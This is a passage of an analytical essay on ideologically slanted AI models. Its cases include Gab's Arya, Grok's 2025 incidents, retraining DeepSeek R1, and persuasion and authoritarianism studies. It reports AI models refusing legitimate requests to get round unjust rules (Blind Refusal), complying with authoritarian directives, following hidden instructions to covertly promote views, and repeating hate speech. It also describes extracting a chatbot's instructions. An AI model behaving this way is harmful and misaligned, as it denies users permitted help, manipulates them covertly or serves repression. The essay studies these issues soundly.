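Gab is open about its politics. Thalen reports in *'Based AI'* that Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, called on fellow Christians to join an "AI arms race" against tools such as ChatGPT, which he considered slanted towards liberal views. In early 2024 the company launched almost 100 chatbots, including one that played Adolf Hitler without a parody label.

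Gilbert reports in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that Arya, the default chatbot, responded to prompts designed to reveal its instructions by listing several, including to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated and to oppose vaccines. Models sometimes invent instructions when asked for them, so a list obtained this way is weaker evidence than a published prompt. If the list is accurate, Gab told users what kind of assistant they were getting but not which historical facts it had been instructed to deny.

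Later posts fit those instructions. The Antisemitism Research Center collected replies that Gab's AI account posted on X in July 2025, in which Arya affirmed the medieval lie that Jews murder Christian children and endorsed the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory. A campaign group naturally selects the worst examples, so the collection shows that Arya made such claims but not how often. It also doesn't show whether Arya could summarise an opponent's argument fairly, or how well it helped with homework and recipes.

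Torba presents Gab's AI as Christian, but a religious model need not behave like Arya. The blogger Boucher describes BibleGPT, a much smaller project that returned a relevant Bible passage when a user described a situation. This narrow task gave it little chance to misrepresent anyone.

No openly left-wing assistant seems to have attracted comparable attention. The Chinese models are officially socialist, but they often refuse to help people organise, so they are a poor guide to how a trade union's assistant would behave. Without a left-wing counterpart to Gab, the effects of building in an ideology are hard to separate from those of Gab's particular beliefs.

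### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI describes Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", but it has repeatedly changed the instructions that shape Grok's political answers.

The clearest case of a political instruction interfering with an assistant's ordinary work began on 14 May 2025, when Grok started telling users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes one person who asked about a picture of a dog and got a long reply about the killing of white farmers.

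xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Its statement, quoted by IT-Online, said the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy. The company restored the old prompt, began publishing its prompts and promised stricter review. It had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee for instructions that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation.

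The statement explains how this happened but not why. Musk had often promoted the same claims about South Africa, so many people suspected he was involved, but that is an inference.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that an update to code upstream of the chatbot, independent of the underlying language model, had been active for 16 hours (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). The company then tested parts of the instructions separately to find the cause. It blamed instructions to Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI said these instructions led Grok to repeat and reinforce users' hate speech to keep them engaged.

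This explanation is plausible, since a model told to match the tone of an antisemitic thread may well write antisemitic replies. But the line about political correctness was a political choice, so the incident wasn't purely a software fault. The incident also exposed a limit of xAI's new transparency, because a published prompt helps people check a model only if it includes all the instructions the model receives.

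The New York Times tested how xAI's prompts, as distinct from the underlying model, affected Grok's political answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under several of xAI's past prompts. By 11 July, changes to the prompts had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers.

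This is good evidence that xAI's instructions caused much of the shift, but they didn't give Grok a consistent ideology. The newspaper found that about a third of the answers moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

Grok could also repeat its owner's views without any visible instruction to do so. When AFP asked Grok 4 whether humans should colonise Mars, it first looked up Musk's latest posts on the subject, then gave his opinion as its main answer. Yet the Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) included an instruction to give a non-partisan viewpoint on subjective political questions. Training may have taught the model to treat Musk's views as its own, or the model may have inferred who owned it.

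### Grok in 2026

Later versions of Grok are more restrained about Nazism but still lean right on some subjects. In Timoneda's tests in July 2026, Grok 4.3 condemned Nazism every time, even when the user had expressed sympathy for it.

On abortion, Grok 4.3 declined to take a position in 85% of its answers. When it did answer after users pressed it twice, its replies averaged 0.8 out of 10 for strongly conservative users, close to a total ban, and 3.9 for strongly liberal users. Grok 3, which Timoneda had tested in February, agreed with both sides, and its replies to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2. The newer version still accommodated conservatives but no longer accommodated liberals.

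This change is hard to see in an average over all answers, where the two versions score 5.1 and 4.7 if we count each refusal as a neutral 5. The group averages come from a minority of the conversations, so their exact values are uncertain, but the change for liberal users is large. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended it.

Grok also adjusted its answers to the user on climate change, where a fair answer depends mostly on evidence. Its answers scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, and 6.8 when the user was strongly sceptical. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics described the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated. Four of the other five assistants barely changed their answers, and the fifth, Google's Gemma, avoided about half of the sceptics' questions.

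Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, offers a different kind of evidence because every reader sees the same text. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a program that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. The program scored about 89% of Republicans' biographies as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats', so the average for Democrats hardly moved.

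For example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law restricting abortion, while Grokipedia's version of the sentence introduces him as a "longstanding pro-life advocate".

Favouritism towards Republicans doesn't explain the pattern well. Among politicians who had served in Congress, Grokipedia made the most liberal sound more liberal and the most conservative sound more conservative. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money got no detectable extra shift, though there were only 27 of them. The model may be writing about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The program used to measure slant can't distinguish an author who holds a view from one who describes it, so it may overstate the slant.

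Grok therefore isn't a single-ideology model the way Arya is. xAI has pushed Grok's answers to the right, and Miller reports for Fox News that the company promoted a newer version as the only "non-woke" platform. But Grok also copies the user's views, and much of what it writes about politics matches neither Musk's views nor a party's.

### Can retraining remove a built-in line?

Changing a system prompt takes minutes, but it may not be enough to fix a model's behavior. After the July incident, Musk said he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt. In a post quoted by Maginative, he blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

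In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone can download. A month later Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a version it had fine-tuned to remove Chinese censorship. It called this version R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected about 40,000 user prompts for the training, according to There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products. Downloading R1 avoids any filters on DeepSeek's website, so the fact that Perplexity had to retrain it suggests that some of the restrictions were in the model.

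According to the notes published with *R1 1776*, Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely it was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. eWeek reports that the retrained model would discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs, and that Perplexity found no loss of reasoning ability. These are the company's own results, but they make it likely that a developer can remove many political refusals without making a model worse at mathematics.

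Perplexity's test doesn't show whether the retraining added a different political line. The company calls the new model "unbiased", but the test measured whether the model evaded questions, not whether its answers were balanced. On Hugging Face, where Perplexity published the model, one user complained that the company had replaced the censorship with biased content about China. The user gave no measurements, and the test couldn't refute the complaint.

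If a user asks whether Taiwan is part of China, a model that gives only Beijing's position is plainly following a political line. A retrained model that gives only the case for independence would pass a test for evasion, because it answers directly and censors nothing that Beijing wanted hidden. To show that it had removed Beijing's line without substituting another, Perplexity would need supporters of each position to judge the model's answers.

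## Do slanted models change what their users think?

A slanted model can change people's political opinions, at least if they discuss the subject with it at some length. Slipping arguments into its help with everyday tasks seems to have much less effect. In an experiment from November 2026, one openly persuasive conversation shifted opinion on an economic policy by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point.

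Suppose a developer wants users to support a higher minimum wage. Its model could argue openly for the increase in a conversation that is plainly about wages. It could also slant its ordinary help without saying so, for example by dwelling on the gains to workers when a user only asks what a minimum wage is. Or it could persuade by omission, giving an accurate answer that never mentions job losses.

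*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A model that persuades openly can still deceive people by inventing evidence, but they at least know there is an argument to resist.

### Hidden slant in ordinary help

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral, and the researchers didn't tell participants that it might be biased.

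In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, and rated their opinions before and after. Most began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. Even so, Democrats who used the conservative model moved to the right of those who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal model became less supportive of conservative causes. On causes that liberals usually support, the neutral model also moved members of both parties to the left, and the liberal model moved them no further.

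In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it. These are the average changes, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose model had the opposite politics:

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
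| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The slanted models used similar persuasive techniques to the neutral one but emphasised different things, such as citizens' safety or a more equal society. About 54% of the people who used a slanted model noticed the slant, and they changed their answers about as much as those who didn't. This is only weak evidence that noticing the slant doesn't protect people from it, because the sample was small and people who notice bias may differ in other ways from those who don't.

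A chatbot's emphasis can influence users even when the facts stay the same. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people used chatbots that framed US defence spending around different values. The framing changed people's budget choices, but over half of the liberals whose chatbot favoured an increase moved further towards their original position instead.

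Some chatbots are slanted by design, but *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested models that had no instructions to persuade. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 695 registered voters discussed Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, all of which favoured Biden. After five exchanges, Biden's lead among the participants had grown from 0.7% to 4.6%.

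That figure makes the change look larger than it was. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates, and Biden's average share rose only from 50.8 to 52.4. The lead counts anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as a full vote for that candidate, so a move from 50 to 51 affects it as much as a move from 50 to 100. The models raised Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points relative to 240 voters who wrote about politics without a chatbot.

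A stronger slant didn't always have more influence. Llama 3 was the most pro-Biden of the three models and moved undecided voters the most, but it moved Trump's supporters the least. Some of them complained about the models' bias and became more committed to Trump. Potter and colleagues also couldn't show that the slant itself caused the shift, rather than some other feature of the conversations.

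Some evidence suggests that unintended slant does not have a large effect on users' views. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models explicitly told to argue for a side clearly changed people's views. Models that only gave information had no detectable effect, and the results ruled out any effect large enough to matter by the standard the researchers had set in advance. A deliberately partisan model may therefore be a greater concern than an ordinary assistant with a mild lean.

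### What a model leaves out

Potter and colleagues also asked 18 models about the candidates' policies on 45 topics. The models declined to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies 36% of the time, compared with 17% for Trump's. Their answers about positive effects averaged 170 words for Biden's policies and 147 for Trump's.

This shows what the models left out, but not how the omissions affected voters. The usual method, asking people's opinions before and after a conversation, is badly suited to measuring that effect. If someone who supports a higher minimum wage never hears about possible job losses, their opinion stays the same and the experiment records no effect. A better test would give two groups the same answers, but include a paragraph on job losses for only one group, then measure both groups' knowledge and opinions.

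### Persuasion and accuracy

Open persuasion is much better studied. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then compared their opinions with those of a group that had no persuasive conversation.

Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that second instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

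Extra training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. A party that wanted a persuasive model would therefore not need the largest one.

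The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones, not that false claims are more convincing. In later experiments by some of the same researchers, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. Models could substantially raise or lower belief, but they were far worse at promoting conspiracies when told to give only accurate information. The same instruction would restrain a partisan model less on the minimum wage, since either side can make a strong case using only true statements.

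### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

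The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. These are the shifts relative to the control group:

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
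| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this coaching didn't significantly improve their results. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

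The AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it delivers. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

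In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the single conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

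### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most people don't use chatbots that have been instructed to change their minds. A more common worry is that small nudges add up. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that selective facts and built-in assumptions can compound into significant influence. Katharina Reinecke, one of Fisher's co-authors, asked in remarks carried by PsyPost what would happen if people used biased models for years.

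Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this directly in a field experiment. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- The second group used an unmodified chatbot.
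- The third group used an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

| Treatment | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert argument, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's attitudes vary.

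This experiment is the best evidence so far on covert influence in ordinary use, because participants chose what to talk about. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Shortly before, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) had argued that the strong effects found in studies have not shown up in real politics. But small shifts would be hard to spot in an election, so their absence from the news is weaker evidence than the experiment.

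### Why the open conversation did more

The simplest explanation is limited exposure. Suppose someone has five conversations a day with a chatbot for eight weeks, or 280 in total. If politics comes up as often as Anthropic found in US conversations with Claude, about 16 of them will touch on it. If one in 16 of those concerns the minimum wage, a covertly slanted chatbot will have only one conversation in which it could influence the user's view on that issue.

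A model that adds political claims to an unrelated task also has to keep them brief, because a user who wants help with a payroll spreadsheet would notice 37 claims about the minimum wage. In the 2025 British experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, three claims in an aside would correspond to about 1 point, and 37 to about 11. This calculation is rough, but the experiment that slowed the AI down also suggests that the amount of argument matters.

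Timing may also have contributed, because the open conversation came after the eight weeks of ordinary use and its effect had less time to fade than that of an argument made in the first week. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. That can't fully explain open persuasion's effect, because some of the effect in the 2026 British experiments lasted for months.

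Being open about the aim probably didn't make the conversation more persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing people the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions reduced its influence on their views of all 60 British policies tested. The results may differ because the studies disclosed different amounts or covered different subjects.

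People may also resist an AI less than they would a human opponent. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants argued back less, and changed their minds more, when they believed they were talking to an AI. Many thought its position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. An openly socialist model might benefit from the same assumption. But this can't explain the gap between covert and open argument, because participants in both groups knew they were using a chatbot.

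The eight-week experiment's covert and open treatments differed in exposure, amount of argument, attention and timing, so it can't separate their effects. Fisher and colleagues' results help a little by showing that concealment alone doesn't prevent influence. Their participants had to discuss each topic with the model, and a hidden slant did shift their opinions. But the topics were obscure, and people may hold firmer views on economic policy. A cleaner test would have all participants discuss the same policy for the same length of time and tell only half of them about the chatbot's aim.

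### A population with only one model

These experiments changed one source of information, and participants could still read newspapers, argue with colleagues and consult other chatbots. None of the experiments tested a population with access to only one model, where a built-in ideology could matter most.

In such a population, a user who never heard about job losses couldn't find out by asking another assistant. Friends and colleagues would have used the same model, so they would be less likely to supply the missing argument. Small effects may roughly offset each other when half the public uses a left-leaning model and half a right-leaning one, but with a single model, a 1-percentage-point shift in a country of 30 million voters would change 300,000 minds in the same direction.

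The argument that chatbots can't force anyone into a debate would also be weaker if a government controlled the only permitted assistant, because it could make open conversations with that assistant part of every school day. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build the most persuasive models could gain similar leverage by deciding which positions those models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access.

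The effect could also be smaller than these experiments suggest. People who know that the state controls their only assistant might distrust it, as some of Trump's supporters distrusted models that favoured Biden. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning different assistants to whole schools or workplaces and following the people there for several years, although anyone with a phone could still consult other sources.

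## Is a model built for one ideology inherently authoritarian?

A model built for one ideology isn't inherently authoritarian. It can be authoritarian because its ideology recommends repression, because it misrepresents people who disagree, or because a government bans all other models, but a model can have one ideology without any of these being true.

The argument for the opposite view goes like this:

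1. A single-ideology model presents one ideology as the only sound one.
2. A model that does this shuts out dissent.
3. Shutting out dissent is authoritarian.
4. Therefore a single-ideology model is authoritarian, whatever its ideology.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "shutting out dissent" means the same thing each time. Both conditions are doubtful.

### Having one view and allowing only one

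Suppose someone asks three socialist models for the best case against a higher minimum wage. The first sets out the case well and explains why many socialists aren't convinced. The second sets it out equally well, then says it is wrong on every point. The third replies that only employers and the people they pay believe such things.

The model that explains why socialists aren't convinced leaves room for reasonable disagreement, so it is a counterexample to premise 1. The model that rejects the opponents' case on every point presents socialism as the only sound view, but its user still learns what the opponents think. Only the model that insults the opponents withholds their case from the user.

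Some ideologies require a fair hearing for their opponents. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that people who know only their own side know little of it, and that they should hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them. A model built faithfully on Mill's liberalism would therefore have to present the arguments against it.

At the other extreme, a model faithfully built on a doctrine of one-party rule will recommend suppressing the opposition. Authoritarian content is inherent in that model, but it comes from the doctrine rather than from the model's having a single ideology, since a model that promoted one-party rule alongside two other ideologies would give some of the same advice.

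Premise 1 is more plausible as a claim about what tends to happen. Fine-tuning a model on one side's answers may well make it worse at explaining the other side, although researchers haven't tested this properly. But developers can train against that tendency, so it isn't inherent.

### Three ways to shut out dissent

A socialist newspaper that never prints a libertarian column shuts out dissent in one sense. A ministry that closes the libertarian newspaper shuts it out in another. The argument moves between these senses:

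| What "shuts out dissent" could mean | Is it true of single-ideology models? | Is it authoritarian? |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves dissent out of answers unless someone asks | Often | No |
| The model refuses to state dissenting views, or distorts them | Sometimes | Yes, in its conduct |
| People can't hear or voice dissent anywhere | Only if someone has removed the alternatives | Yes, as a form of control |

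The argument holds only if some sense is both true of every single-ideology model and authoritarian, and none of the three is.

If most of a country consults one assistant, leaving a view out of its answers could amount to keeping that view from the public. That worry is reasonable, but it is about the model's reach, and it applies just as much to a popular general-purpose model that leaves the same view out by accident.

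### Can a technology be authoritarian?

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a technology can be political in two ways. Its design can settle a dispute within a community, or the technology itself can be "inherently political", meaning that it seems to require, or to be strongly compatible with, a particular arrangement of power.

His example of a claim about inherently political technology comes from the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who argued that more nuclear power must lead society toward authoritarianism. Hayes thought dispersed solar power was more compatible with freedom and equality. Such claims rest on the idea that some technologies need guards, secrecy and central command to run safely, while others, such as rooftop solar panels, do not.

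A single-ideology model doesn't require an authoritarian government. Rozado built RightWingGPT for less than $300 in computing costs, and a trade union or a parish could do something similar without anyone's permission.

Whether such models are strongly compatible with authoritarian rule is a harder question, because they have features that would suit a censor. Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user sees a model's refusal. A restriction in a model applies to every new way of phrasing a request and to private tasks such as drafting and translating, which social media censors never touched. But a general-purpose model with a few forbidden topics has all these features too, and openly partisan models also suit a democracy in which several parties compete for votes.

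Winner's idea of a design that settles a dispute fits language models better. His best-known case is the roughly 200 low overpasses that the New York official Robert Moses had built over Long Island's parkways. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too little for a twelve-foot bus. Drawing on a biography of Moses, Winner wrote that the aim was to keep out poor and black people, who mostly travelled by public transport. The exclusion was built into the overpasses and did not depend on how anyone used the road. Similarly, if a developer trains a model never to state the employers' case on wages, the omission is there before any user types a question.

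The history behind this example is disputed. Woolgar and Cooper put Moses's bridges among the "urban legends" of their field in the title of a 1999 article. The distinction holds even if the story is wrong, but the dispute is a reason not to infer a designer's politics from the design alone.

In Winner's less famous example, the mechanical tomato harvester, nobody was plotting against small growers. The machine cost over $50,000, so it suited only large farms. After its introduction, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The closest parallel in AI is the cost of training a large general-purpose model, which few companies can afford. If any language models push society toward concentrated power, these large models are more likely to do so than the cheap partisan versions other people make from them.

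### Mumford's bribe and Pitt's challenge

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), the critic Lewis Mumford distinguished technologies by who directs them. He described democratic technology as small in scale and actively directed by the craftsman or farmer who uses it. He described authoritarian technology as centralised and immensely powerful, and traced it back to the work armies of the ancient kings.

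He thought modern people accept the authoritarian kind because of a "magnificent bribe". The system offers them food, transport, medical care and entertainment, as long as they take only what it provides. He wrote that "once one opts for the system no further choice remains."

An assistant that tutors children, drafts letters and answers medical questions fits this description far better than a party's manifesto chatbot. A partisan model that runs on its user's computer would be closer to Mumford's democratic technology, although one on a party's server would still be under the party's direction. Mumford wanted to cut the system back until it permitted "human alternatives", and whether a language model permits them is a more useful test than whether it has an ideology.

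Small scale doesn't guarantee safety, however. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems used for purposes such as surveillance and predictive policing, found that fragmented systems can contribute to authoritarianism, just as centralised ones do. Fragmented systems also escape oversight because they are decentralised. If every local office of a ruling party ran its own assistant, a court or newspaper might find it harder to inspect them all than to inspect one national model.

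The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014) that artefacts carry no values and that only people's uses of them are good or bad. If he is right, no artefact could be inherently political, so no model could be inherently authoritarian. Few philosophers defend this view explicitly, and Heyndels names Pitt as the one clear exception.

Pitt's view poses a fair challenge to his critics, who need to show that talk of values in a machine is more than a figure of speech. They usually reply that a technology can make certain actions much more likely, a point that an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) makes about guns.

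A pattern of refusal or distortion can belong to a language model rather than to its user's purpose, and anyone can observe it. Suppose a student writing an essay asks two models for the case against a minimum wage. One explains it, and the other replies that no such case exists. The student's purpose is the same both times, so the difference must come from the models or their instructions.

Pitt's argument about control is stronger. Inspecting the model would not show whether the student can stop using it and ask somebody else, because that depends on laws, prices and school rules.

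### Tests of content

Researchers have tried to measure models' attitudes to authority directly, but mostly in general-purpose models. The results therefore can't establish how single-ideology models behave, though they provide a baseline.

*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) treats democracy versus authoritarianism as a separate dimension from left versus right. The first concerns how people gain and lose power, and the second concerns what they do with it. For example, a government could raise the minimum wage by a free vote or by decree. If the two dimensions are separate, we can't tell whether a model favours unchecked power just from knowing that it is socialist or conservative.

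The researchers tested eight models in English and Mandarin in three ways. The first test was the F-scale, a set of 30 statements that psychologists published in 1950 to detect authoritarian attitudes. One statement claims that obedience is among the most important virtues for children. Scores run from 1 to 6, with a midpoint of 3.5. In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.89 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.03, which indicate clear disagreement with the statements. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin, although the difference was statistically significant for only four of them. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score, 3.86 in Mandarin.

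Next, they asked 39 survey-style questions about the leader of each of 197 countries and averaged the answers on a scale from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Authoritarian leaders, English | Democratic leaders, English | Authoritarian leaders, Mandarin | Democratic leaders, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
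| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Every model favoured democratic leaders in both languages. The gap was smaller in Mandarin for six of the eight, and slightly larger for Gemini and Grok.

Finally, the researchers asked for role models from 222 nationalities. About 14% of all the people named in English, and 19% in Mandarin, were political figures whom another model classified as authoritarian, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. This is probably less bad than it sounds, because the models seem to have treated "role model" as something like "famous leader". They named fewer authoritarians, but still some, when the researchers defined the term.

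A test of a model's opinions can miss a clear case of political restriction. In English, DeepSeek's answers favored democratic leaders over authoritarian ones by a slightly wider margin than GPT-4o's did, but Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek's models refuse many questions about Chinese politics.

*AuAu*, the most thorough follow-up from 2026, criticises the F-scale as an early and contested measure. It tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States with 15 questionnaires, 120 short scenarios and 1,000 realistic writing requests about politics. The tests looked for submission to authority, strong attachment to traditional norms, and support for harming people whom authorities have singled out.

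A model's country of origin didn't predict its score. Grok 4.1, the European model EuroLLM and the Russian model GigaChat had the most authoritarian scores. Roughly 1% to 8% of each model's answers to the realistic requests were authoritarian. Scores on the multiple-choice questionnaire had almost no correlation with these rates, although this is very uncertain because only 14 models were compared. The weak correlation is another reason not to read much into the F-scale results.

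*AuAu* also tested the models with a hidden instruction to promote authoritarian views secretly. The instruction made 15 of the 17 models more authoritarian, with a very large effect on the realistic requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the instruction, and the researchers couldn't explain why YandexGPT 5 didn't change. An operator can therefore make a general-purpose model with no built-in ideology produce authoritarian content by writing a paragraph of instructions.

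### Tests of obedience

Other tests measure what models will do for people in power and for people subject to it. Andrew Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian rulers, such as identifying protest organisers or targeting a company's critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests, while Grok 4 complied with about half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When the immediate task looked routine and only the wider project was authoritarian, all five complied almost every time.

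For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote requests for help getting around rules that were plainly unjust, absurd or illegitimate, including one from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. The 18 model configurations they tested failed to help 75% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when the request posed no separate danger. The models discussed the reasons for doubting the rule in over half of all cases, but often still didn't help.

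*Blind Refusal* (2026), a Philosophy of Computing newsletter post about the work, pairs the two findings that models tend to carry out authoritarian directives and that they tend not to help people resist them. Together, these tendencies look like deference to authority.

Comparing individual models suggests that part of the pattern reflects how cautious each model is in general. GPT-5.4 seems cautious with everyone. It resisted every direct authoritarian request, but it also helped with only about 10% of requests to get around bad rules. Grok 4, which seems more permissive overall, complied with half of the authoritarian requests and helped with 58% of the requests to get around bad rules and a third of those to get around fair ones. Claude and Gemini were better at telling good rules from bad, though not reliably, so the tests don't measure caution alone.

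### Four cases

The three senses of "authoritarian" give different verdicts on models that all promote a single set of values:

| Model | Authoritarian content? | Authoritarian conduct? | Authoritarian control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party's openly labelled manifesto assistant | Only if the manifesto is | Only if it distorts or refuses to state rivals' views | No, if voters can go elsewhere |
| A church's teaching assistant | Depends on the doctrine | Depends on how it answers doubters | Usually not, but it could be for members who can't easily leave |
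| A general-purpose model tuned only to liberal-democratic values | No | Yes, if it won't explain the views of democracy's critics | Only if someone removes its rivals |
| A state model with no permitted rival | Possibly | Probably | Yes |

Like the trade union's assistant, the party's assistant is openly labelled, so voters know which side it is on. It can still describe a rival party's reasons accurately if they ask.

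A model built for one ideology might decline to discuss anything outside its party's manifesto. Whether this is authoritarian depends on whether it treats dissent differently from other subjects. An assistant that suggests recipes but won't describe a rival party's policy is avoiding dissent, while one that also declines questions about recipes and football has a narrow job.

A party with an assistant built for its ideology might later win an election, install that assistant in every school and ban the others. The model would be the same, but the government would now be using it for authoritarian control. This is the clearest reason to think that such control isn't inherent in a model.

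A church's AI assistant that teaches traditional doctrine on marriage and obedience could score badly on *AuAu*, which counts strong attachment to traditional norms as one component of authoritarianism. That component reflects something about the doctrine, but a church that can't punish anyone for disagreeing isn't exercising authoritarian control by teaching it.

However, leaving a church can be harder than closing a browser tab. Pattison and colleagues class faith groups and trade unions as "semi-voluntary", between states, which people are usually born into, and clubs, which they choose. A teenager in a strict religious family may have no other AI assistant and could lose a great deal by leaving the faith.

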